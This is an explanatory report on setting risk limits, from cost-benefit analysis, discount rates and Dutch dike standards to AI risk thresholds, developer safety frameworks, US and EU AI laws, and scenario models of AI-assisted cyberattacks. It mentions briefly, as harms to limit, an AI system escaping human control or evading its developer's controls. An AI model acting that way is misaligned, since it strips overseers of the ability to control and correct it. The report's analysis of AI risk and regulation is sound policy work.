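The full device is worth buying at a 3% discount rate but not at 7%, though it saves the same drivers either way. The basic device is the better buy at both rates. An analyst who used 3% and compared the full device only with doing nothing would have recommended it and missed the better option.

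### Cost as a balance: American regulation

American agencies write this kind of analysis, called a regulatory impact analysis, for every major rule. Under an executive order from 1993, they should adopt a rule only if its benefits justify its costs, unless the law requires otherwise. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the analyses and sets out the method in its Circular A-4.

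In the first version of the circular, from 2003, OMB told agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7%. Its 2023 revision lowered the rate to 2%, and lower still for effects in the distant future. The change matters little for a device that lasts ten years, but a great deal for slow or distant harms. A loss of $1 billion a century from now counts as $138 million today at 2%, $52 million at 3% and just over $1 million at 7%. In a footnote to the draft revision, OMB also encouraged analysts to consider whether a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed the footnote and asked for a discount rate of zero where harm is irreversible. Discounting assumes that people can invest a resource and have more of it later, which is not true of a resource that is permanently lost.

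The revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 until February 2025, when OMB rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Cordes (2026), an economist who reviewed the draft for OMB, thinks the older text is still useful but could have been improved.

President Trump had ordered the change in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). It requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and limits the total cost each agency's rules may add in a year. The limit applies only to costs, so an agency requiring the basic device would have to find $1 billion of savings in older rules, even though the new rule would be worth $0.82 billion more than it cost. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this requirement in effect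 replaces the benefit-cost test with a narrower comparison of costs and cost savings. The circular still governs how agencies calculate benefits, but a favourable result now counts for less.

### Cost as a weighted balance: the British test

British law requires employers to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. A court explained what this means in 1949, after an unsupported mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. The judges weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it. An employer may refuse a safety measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, so a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory.

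The law sets no ratio of costs to benefits at which disproportion becomes gross. HSE suggested starting points to the Sizewell B inquiry: costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. The ratio therefore rises as a risk approaches the upper of Britain's two bounds.

In the delivery driver example, the employer would buy only the basic device under a simple balance, because moving up to the full device costs an extra $1.20 billion and brings only $0.61 billion in extra benefits. Under the factor of three, the employer would have to buy the full device, because the extra cost is only about twice the extra benefit.

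Judged by a simple balance of costs and benefits, this wastes about $0.6 billion that could have bought more safety elsewhere. One reason to accept the waste is that the employer both prepares the estimate and pays the bill, so it has a motive to exaggerate costs and understate risks. With a factor of three, the employer cannot escape the duty by exaggerating moderately. The factor also leaves some room for risks the analyst has missed.

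### Cost as the source of the limit: Dutch dikes

American and British regulators use cost to judge particular measures, but the mathematician David van Dantzig used it to calculate the limit itself. On 1 February 1953 the sea broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government's Delta Commission needed to know how high to rebuild them. Van Dantzig wrote in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956) that until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood yet observed. But records from Hook of Holland showed no sign of a maximum flood height. Higher floods became rarer at a steady rate, so a dike of any height had some chance of being too low.

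TU Delft's *Optimization Example* sets out his calculation in modern notation. The probability that the sea rises above a dike of height h in a given year is

P = e^(−(h − A)/B)

where A and B come from the flood records. If the dike fails, the area behind it suffers total damage D. Raising the dike from its present height h₀ costs a fixed sum I₀ plus an amount I for each metre. Future losses count at a reduced discount rate r, the interest rate minus the growth of national wealth, because a richer country has more to lose. The total cost is then

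I₀ + I(h − h₀) + P·D/r

The last term is the expected yearly loss, P·D, converted into a single sum today. A higher dike raises the second term and shrinks the third. The total is lowest where the last centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as the losses it prevents, and solving for that point gives

optimal P = I·B·r / D

Van Dantzig's formula calculates a risk limit from the cost of a dike and the damage a flood would cause. The limit is stricter when the potential damage is greater and looser when the dike is more expensive.

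For South Holland the commission used I = 40.1 million guilders per metre, B = 0.33 metres, r = 0.015 and D = 24.2 billion guilders. The optimal flood probability was 1 in 125,000 per year, and the optimal height was 5.83 metres. At this height the expected loss is about 200,000 guilders a year, and the present value of all future losses is about 13 million guilders. Another centimetre of height would reduce that present value by 3%, or about 400,000 guilders, which is the cost of adding the centimetre.

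Van Dantzig admitted that several of the inputs were "rather badly known". He took the most pessimistic reasonable value for each, doubled the losses to allow for things that have no market price, and arrived at 6.73 metres. He thought this too gloomy and settled on roughly 6 metres. His answer varied little because each extra metre of dike cuts the probability of a flood about twentyfold. In the Delta Commission's version, doubling the damage adds only 23 centimetres. Analysts can't count on this stability for other technologies, where the next unit of safety may cost far more than the last.

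Politicians chose a looser figure than the formula gave. They required the dikes of South Holland to withstand water levels that occur on average once in 10,000 years, and river defences to withstand levels that occur once in 1,250 years. Engineers expected floods to be rarer than this, because a dike can survive somewhat more than its design level. But a later national study found that many river dikes built to the 1-in-1,250 standard had a yearly probability of failure nearer 1 in 100, because dikes can also fail when the ground beneath or inside them gives way. The old standard limited how often the water exceeded a certain height, which was easier to calculate than the probability of a flood, but flooding was the harm people cared about.

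Since 2017, Dutch standards have limited the probability of flooding. Each stretch of dike has a warning value, the yearly flood probability at which its managers must plan reinforcements, and a looser legal minimum. Nearly all warning values lie between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000. The government set them so that nobody behind the dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood. It made them stricter where a cost-benefit calculation justified it or where many people could die at once. The water authorities have until 2050 to bring every dike up to standard.

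Dutch economists have also corrected the formula. Eijgenraam showed in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* that the expected yearly loss should stay roughly constant as the economy grows. If the property behind a dike doubles in value, the permitted probability of a flood should halve, so a limit derived from costs needs regular revision.

### Break-even analysis

Van Dantzig could estimate flood frequency from records going back to 1888, but American officials had no comparable records for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. In its *Draft Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulation* (2003), OMB asked the public how agencies could better analyse homeland security rules, and the Department of Homeland Security came to rely on break-even analysis. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) describes this method as one way analysts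 can help officials make a choice that is partly a value judgement.

The analyst works backwards from the cost. Suppose a security rule costs $100 million a year and the attack it is meant to stop would do $10 billion of damage. The rule breaks even if it prevents one such attack every 100 years. Officials then judge whether it will prevent at least that many, which can be much easier than estimating how many it will prevent.

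Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the research institute RAND applied the method in 2008 to a rule requiring travellers to show passports or similar documents at American land borders. They took an estimate of expected terrorism losses, between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion a year, from a model built for insurers. The rule would have to reduce those losses by 7% to 13% to justify its cost. If the true risk were half the model's estimate, the required reduction would double to between 14% and 26%.

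Break-even analysis gives a clear answer when the required effect is tiny or absurdly large. A required effect of around 10% is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether checking passports prevents a tenth of terrorism losses. The method also needs an estimate of the damage, and officials can make almost any rule break even by assuming a large enough attack. Gibson and Tang of the Harvard Kennedy School consider break-even analysis for AI regulation, where the same difficulty would arise.

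The 2003 circular also suggests presenting several plausible scenarios when analysts cannot assign probabilities. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, objects that the circular gives no guidance on how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results. One technique he discusses is a weighted average of the best and worst cases. If one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another $10 billion, an official who puts a weight of 0.7 on the worse one would plan for 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = $7.3 billion. The weight expresses how cautious the official is, so it has to come from a political decision rather than from data.

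### Criticisms and replies

Many people object to putting a price on life. Defenders reply that the figure is a value for small reductions in risk, and that governments can't avoid using one. A government that chooses the basic device over the full one saves $1.2 billion and accepts about 50 more deaths over ten years, so it has valued preventing a death at less than $24 million, even if nobody wrote the number down. This is a good answer to people who want no figure at all, but a weaker one to people who object to basing the figure on wages. Wages reflect the risks people accept in exchange for pay, and someone living beside a chemical plant isn't paid for the risk.

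Critics also complain that the method adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. A measure can pass even if poor people bear the cost and rich people get the benefit, because the test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. Using one value of life for everyone removes part of the problem, because poor people can afford to pay less for safety and would otherwise get less protection. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues for going further by counting a dollar for more when it goes to someone with a low income. The 2023 circular allowed this, with weights under which a dollar counted about 2.6 times as much for a person on half the median income as for a person on the median income. Opponents say that taxes and benefits are a better way to redistribute money, and that weights give analysts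 another way to reach the answer they want. In the most serious cases, a separate limit on individual risk can protect the people who lose out.

Critics also say that regulators overestimate costs in advance, partly because their information comes from the companies that will have to pay. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson checked this in 2000 by comparing forecast and actual costs for 28 rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. But for the environmental and workplace rules in the sample, forecasts of cost per unit of pollution or risk removed were too low about as often as too high. Total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules achieved less than expected, so the forecast benefits were probably too high as well. These findings give regulators reason to check old forecasts, but not to cut every cost estimate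 automatically.

Benefits that have no number are the most serious problem, because a reader who looks only at the final total will treat them as zero. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when setting limits on air pollution (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). It still puts a dollar figure on the costs to industry. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can fairly call this a misuse of the method, since even under the 2003 circular agencies should describe the benefits they cannot quantify and consider a break-even calculation.

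They can also point out that outsiders can catch mistakes in published numbers. The EPA projected net benefits from scrapping vehicle emissions standards. *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes an analysis that corrected the agency's assumptions and accounting errors and found a net loss of $670 billion. If the agency has not estimated a health benefit, outsiders have to produce the whole estimate themselves instead of correcting an existing one.

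## Choosing a risk limit for an AI system

The engineers who set risk limits for dikes and reactors knew which harm they had to prevent, whether a flood or a release of radiation. A general-purpose model can contribute to many kinds of harm, from fraud to an epidemic, and people use it through products that its developer did not build. A numerical limit for such a model means very little until whoever sets it has decided which harms count, how to divide the permitted risk among developers, and what to compare the risk with.

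### The harm, the period and the cause

Choosing a limit takes fewer decisions when software has a single job. A regulator of driverless taxis can compare their deaths per mile with those of human drivers. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a limit, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. For example, a faulty update could introduce the same mistake into every taxi overnight, which no human driver could do. The comparison still works for ordinary crashes, but the regulator needs another limit for failures that affect the whole fleet.

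For general-purpose models, Koessler and colleagues suggest separate limits for different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage. A regulator could divide these further by cause, with one limit for deaths from biological attacks and another for deaths from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Narrower categories need stricter limits because each covers a smaller share of the total risk. American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million. The total barely changed, but a company whose fuel is less toxic can now accept more risk from debris.

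Koessler and colleagues think a 12-month period would fit the way companies plan. But they point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so an attack that began with a model's help this year could fall outside the period. A regulator could instead limit the chance that one year's use of a model ever leads to an attack, though analysts would then have to forecast further ahead.

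The regulator also has to say how directly a model must cause a harm for the harm to count toward the limit. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's action. AI has so many uses that this test would cover many harms to which the model contributed only slightly. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that a limit could cover harms that follow directly from developing or using a model, including misuse by criminals, and leave out indirect ones such as unemployment.

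How strict a numerical limit is depends on the harm it covers. For an accident that kills 50 people, a limit of one in a million per year permits one expected death every 20,000 years, which is stricter than almost any rule in force. For the death of all 8 billion people, the same limit permits 8,000 expected deaths a year.

### Sharing a limit among developers

Suppose a government allows the AI industry as a whole a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a stated catastrophe. Ten developers offer five models each, and the government gives every model an equal share:

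1/1,000,000 ÷ (10 × 5) = 2/100,000,000 per year

Each model may have a chance of 2 in 100 million. If the government applied the one-in-a-million figure to each developer or each model instead, it would permit a much larger total risk.

| One in a million per year applies to | Allowed per model | Allowed for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| The whole industry | 0.02 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Each developer | 0.2 in a million | 10 in a million |
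| Each model | 1 in a million | 50 in a million |

Adding up the shares is a cautious approximation. If several models have the same flaw and would cause the same catastrophe, the sum counts that catastrophe more than once and so overstates the total risk.

New developers cause more trouble. If ten more arrive with five models each, every share halves, and the first ten must make their models twice as safe even though those models have not changed. If the government keeps the shares the same, the total permitted risk doubles. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit has the same weakness, because it assumes a fixed number of dangerous failure conditions per aircraft. A share per model also rewards relabelling, because a developer could split five models into ten specialised ones and claim ten shares. A share per developer, here one in ten million, is harder to manipulate. It also lets the developer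 use most of its allowance on its most valuable model.

Equal shares of the industry's limit suit accidents better than misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. If 49 models add no risk and one freely downloadable model adds a chance of 1 in 100,000, the industry's total risk is ten times its limit. No developer could discover this alone, because each knows only its own models. Somebody has to add up the risk across the industry, and a regulator is the obvious candidate.

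### Added risk and its baseline

Koessler and colleagues would usually limit uplift, the risk that AI adds, when AI makes an existing danger worse, as with cyberattacks. If AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, the limit applies to the whole risk because there is no earlier risk to subtract. They say a limit on uplift should be an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

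It is difficult to choose the baseline for measuring how much risk a model adds. In an invented example, the chance of an engineered epidemic without AI is 1 in a million per year. Ten developers release models that offer equally good help, and the chance rises to 11 in a million. An attacker needs only one of the models, so withdrawing any one of them would leave the chance unchanged. Each model on its own would therefore add 10 in a million to the risk in a world without AI, but it adds nothing in a world that already has the other nine. If the government limits each model's added risk to 1 in a million and accepts the second baseline, all ten developers pass, although together they have made an epidemic 11 times as likely.

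Some developers have left themselves room to use this second comparison. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let the companies judge their safeguards against what competitors do. Anthropic's May 2025 version said that if another developer released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because the extra risk from doing so would be small. This is partly reasonable, since a developer that keeps expensive safeguards after its rivals have dropped theirs may lose customers and prevent little harm. But Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A government can prevent this by fixing the baseline, either at a world without AI or at the models available on a particular date.

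### Finding a number

Regulators in other industries have set risk limits by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying another industry, or carrying out a cost-benefit analysis, according to Koessler and colleagues. Copying seems to be the most common method. It works tolerably well for individual risk, where many regulators use a limit of one in a million per year, but it gives almost no guidance for large accidents. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the yearly probability regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

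Maritime regulators estimated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, measuring benefit by the industry's revenue, and applied the same ratio to shipping. This method works poorly for AI because much of the benefit may never appear as revenue. For example, if a scientist uses a cheap model to discover an important drug, the developer earns only a few dollars.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk limit, and encourage companies to experiment with limits in the meantime. Neither can estimate the risk alone, because companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about how many people would misuse a model and how skilled they are. For now, companies choose the limit by default, because releasing a model means accepting some level of risk, even if no one has written that level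 down.

### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, has proposed a limit for the risk of human extinction. In a December 2025 interview with Damian Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he said that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

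The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a guideline for core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is 1,000 times looser than Russell's reactor figure. Russell's figure is closer to the NRC's goal for early deaths among people living near a plant, 5 in 10 million per year. Russell has not always used the same figure either. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports his example of an accepted meltdown risk as one in a million per year. His limit for AI has been steadier, and Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a podcast summary, also gives it as one in 100 million per year.

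Another difference is that the NRC's guideline applies to one reactor, while an extinction limit has to cover all AI everywhere. The fair comparison is therefore with the whole nuclear industry, whose tolerated risk is higher still. The world has more than 400 reactors, and if each one exactly met the guideline, a core would melt somewhere about every 25 years.

On the other side of the comparison is the estimated risk from AI. Whitworth's article lists the chances of catastrophe given by three heads of AI companies: 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% from Elon Musk of xAI and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It attaches no period to any of them. Dividing 10% by Russell's limit of one in 100 million would give a ratio of ten million, but this would be a mistake, because the 10% presumably covers decades and the limit covers a year. For a constant yearly risk r, a total probability p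 over T years converts as follows:

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

A 10% chance spread over a century is about 0.1% per year, and a 25% chance concentrated in ten years is about 2.8% per year. Russell's ratios imply a risk of 0.1% per year, which is 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion, so he does not seem to have divided a risk over decades by an annual limit. His ratios match the lowest of the three estimates spread over a long period, and the other two would give larger ratios.

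Correcting the reactor figure matters more, because it loosens the extinction limit by a factor of a thousand. Russell made his extinction limit 10 to 100 times stricter than his meltdown limit. Applying the same ratio to the NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000 gives an extinction limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million. A risk of 0.1% per year would still be 100 to 1,000 times too high.

The step itself can be challenged as too small or too large. Extinction is much more than 100 times worse than a meltdown. Under HSE's figure for large accidents, one that kills 50 people may happen once in 5,000 years. If accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, one that kills 8 billion should happen no more than once in 800 billion years. HSE never meant its figure to be applied to accidents that large, but on this reckoning Russell's limit is between 800 and 8,000 times too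 lenient. A limit on individual risk would suggest instead that Russell's limit is too strict. HSE regards a one-in-a-million risk of death per year as broadly acceptable, and a one-in-a-million risk of extinction per year would expose each person to the same risk. Anyone who finds this answer absurd is counting something that individual risk leaves out, such as the loss of all future generations.

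The argument has two further gaps. The executives were asked about catastrophe, which may include outcomes short of extinction. They were also talking about AI in general, including systems nobody has built, so we cannot conclude from their figures that current systems are too dangerous to allow. In the same interview, Russell doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI. His argument works better as a condition on building more powerful systems, and he often presents it that way. Koch describes Russell's proposal that developers should have to show, before release, that the risk of losing control is below a defined limit. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes him asking governments to set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence".

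### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

A developer that accepted Russell's limit would have to show that a probability is below one in 100 million, and nobody can currently estimate the risks of general-purpose models nearly that precisely. This is the main reason most developers use capability thresholds. Regulators also use a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues accept computation as a first filter for deciding which models deserve attention, but not as a basis for deciding whether to release one.

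They see several advantages in risk limits. A limit expressed in deaths or dollars applies equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Capability thresholds for the two fields, by contrast, may allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. A risk limit also leaves the company free to find the cheapest effective safeguard. And because the company states the limit in advance, it cannot look at an estimate first and then declare that amount of risk acceptable.

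A company that cannot move its risk limit has more reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among different experts. Instead of asking each expert for the total increase in risk from biological attacks, a company could ask one group about acquiring a pathogen, another about producing it in quantity and a third about releasing it. An expert who sees only one step cannot easily manipulate the overall estimate.

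Companies can move capability thresholds too. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. In July it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk limit to set capability thresholds. The company first states the limit, then models how a capability could lead to harm and looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the threshold against which the company tests its AI systems.

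Suppose the limit says that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 per year to the chance of a large biological attack, and analysts believe that 50 people a year seriously attempt one. If a model with a graduate student's laboratory knowledge raises each person's chance of success by one in a million, it adds 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. If a model with an experienced virologist's knowledge raises each person's chance by 1 in 100,000, it adds 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit. The company should therefore set its capability threshold below the virologist's level and require safeguards for models that reach it. Safeguards that stop nine out of ten attempts would bring the added risk from the virologist-level model back down to 1 in 20,000.

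Testers can find out fairly reliably whether a model knows what a virologist knows, but not whether 50 or 500 people are attempting an attack. With 500, even the graduate-level model would be five times over the limit. A capability threshold is therefore easier to check, but its position is as uncertain as the risk estimate used to set it. Koessler and colleagues allow for this by treating risk limits as one consideration among several. A company that exceeds a limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, rather than cancel the release automatically. They would give risk limits more weight as estimates improve.

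The company still has to write down its assumptions about who might misuse the model. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Thresholds set this way can be too loose, but they can also be too strict, because other obstacles may prevent the harm.

### What laws require

The EU has gone further than any American state. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must model how each serious risk could lead to harm, estimate its probability and severity, and set criteria in advance for judging whether the risk is acceptable. The estimate may be in words instead of numbers, and the criteria must include tiers based on what a model can do. This is close to the combination that Koessler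 and colleagues recommend. But each company writes its own criteria, and the Code sets no maximum level of risk. Companies must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can at least compare them.

American lawmakers have concentrated on severity. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. HSE's figure for large accidents starts at almost the same number of deaths, but it also limits how often such an accident may happen. SB 53 sets no limit on frequency, so a developer cannot tell from the law whether a chance of 1 in 100 is acceptable or a chance of 1 in 10 million is too high.

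New York's legislature came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law and describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good argument against writing particular safeguards into law, but a weaker one against a risk limit, which leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer and need not change when the technology does.

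In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress, proposing federal rules with a similar definition. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill covers foreseeable, material risks of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". This builds a baseline into the definition, and depending on how officials read it, a second developer's dangerous help might not count because the first developer's is already available. According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed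 an imminent one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the September draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Under a duty of care, courts usually decide after the event how much caution was reasonable.

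Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release.

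The word "imminent" restricts when the harm may happen, not how likely it is. If a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an epidemic that kills a million people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, but an official could reasonably conclude that no particular attack is imminent. A limit on probability would determine whether the risk is acceptable, provided that people trusted the estimate.

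### What developers have promised

Developers' own frameworks have the same gap. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published ratings of 12 frameworks in December 2025 and later revised the ratings. The table compares the severities they found in two frameworks with those in the laws and bills.

| Source of the definition | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
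| SB 53 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | "foreseeable and material" |
| FRONTIER Act | 50 or more | $1 billion or more | foreseeable, material |
| Anthropic's draft bill | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | foreseeable, imminent |
| xAI's framework | more than 100 deaths | more than $1 billion | no number |
| OpenAI's framework | thousands | hundreds of billions of dollars | no number |

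OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm is at least 100 times California's. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part. It also declines to set acceptance criteria for models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

SaferAI scored each company's framework from 0 to 100% on whether it states the tolerated risk as a combination of probability and severity. No framework scored above 10%, the mark for barely acknowledging a subject. Meta received 10% for saying it hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks. On the broader criterion of defining a risk tolerance in any form, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

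SaferAI took its criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, so a low score shows that a framework differs from those industries' practice. It does not prove that the company's products are dangerous. The researchers rated only what the frameworks promise, and a company may do more in private. Anthropic issued a new framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed, so its scores describe an older version.

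OpenAI's framework shows that developers can be precise about capabilities. One of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This threshold gives outsiders something to check, but it doesn't specify what OpenAI thinks would happen next or how likely a disaster would have to be before the company stopped.

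### The charge that developers are weakening established limits

Khlaaf and West regard capability thresholds as part of what they call "safety revisionism". They argue that AI companies have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but replaced its limits with vaguer ones of their own, and have used the idea of an arms race with China to justify the change.

Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with military systems and critical infrastructure, where engineers already design to numerical reliability targets. The designer of an emergency shutdown system, for example, chooses one of four safety integrity levels. The lowest allows the system to fail up to one time in ten when needed, and the highest no more than one time in 10,000. A score on a general test of a model's abilities cannot show that a shutdown system built on the model meets either limit. Khlaaf and West point out that aviation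 authorities certify a particular type of aircraft for particular conditions and have no test for vehicles in general.

They also object to Google DeepMind's use of the term "safety case". Elsewhere in engineering, a safety case is an argument that a system meets an existing limit. DeepMind's framework uses one to help set the target for its safeguards. A developer that works this way helps choose the standard that it also argues it has met.

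The charge is convincing for a language model inside a weapon or a power station, where a limit already applies to the job and using AI is no reason to relax it. It is less convincing for misuse by the public. Regulators had never limited the probability that a textbook or a search engine would help someone make a biological weapon, so companies that adopted capability thresholds for this danger had no established limit to weaken. Khlaaf and West note that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime. But governments have mostly dealt with those through treaties, export controls and criminal law, which don't set such a limit either.

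Capability thresholds also have the practical advantage that a company can test a model against them before release and act on the result. If companies had to rely on a risk limit alone, the one with the most optimistic assumptions would pass most easily.

The complaint about who decides the limit is harder to answer. SaferAI gave almost every company 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to tolerate, and the highest score was 10%. Testing capabilities requires expertise that companies have and governments often lack, but deciding how many deaths to risk doesn't require that expertise. A government could set the maximum level of risk and let developers keep capability thresholds as their working test for staying under it.

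## Estimating the risk of an AI system with a scenario model

Developers can use a capability threshold to stay under a risk limit only if someone has estimated how much harm each level of capability would cause. Analysts estimate this with a scenario model, which is a chain of steps from a hazard to a harm, with a number or a range for each step. Scenario models resemble the event trees that nuclear engineers draw, but they usually begin with a person who wants to cause damage rather than a broken pipe.

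In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe how to build a scenario model in six steps. They work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that rated developers' frameworks. They tried the method on cyberattacks, where AI is already increasing the risk and the damage is comparatively easy to express in money.

### The six steps

The analyst first chooses which scenarios to model by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Attackers range from hobbyists to the hacking units of the most capable states. Murray and colleagues' lists for cyberattacks produce 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they keep attacks that have been common historically, drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist breaking into a well-guarded military network, and favour those where AI is likely to help.

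In the second step, the analyst breaks each scenario into four parameters:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success usually needs breaking down further. The team uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or spreading from one computer to others. In an invented ransomware scenario, where criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, an attacker has a 50% chance of getting into the network. One who gets in has a 40% chance of taking control of it, and one who takes control has a 25% chance of locking the files before anyone intervenes. The attack succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5% of the time.

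Experts find narrow questions like these easier to answer than one broad question, but each split adds sources of error. The analyst may leave out a route that an expert answering the broad question would have considered. Experts may also picture different attacks, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could happen.

The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the risk without AI, from incident reports and other historical data. Suppose that 200 attackers make two attempts a year each and that every success costs the victim $5 million:

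200 × 2 × 5% × $5 million = $100 million a year

An outside expert then reviews the figures. The team tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. A test of one reviewer is weak evidence, but other teams could easily repeat it.

Fourth, the analyst picks risk indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI model can do. A trial that compares people working with and without AI gives the fullest evidence, but it is expensive and its results apply only to the model tested. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that testers can give to any model. For cyberattacks they chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

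In the fifth step, experts translate benchmark results into parameters. They imagine an AI model that reliably solves one particular task and every easier one, but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate, for example, an attacker's chance of getting into the network with that AI model's help. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and answer again. In the invented scenario, they conclude that AI would attract 100 more attackers, raise the chance of getting in to 80% and raise the chance of taking control to 50%. The attack now succeeds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10% of the time:

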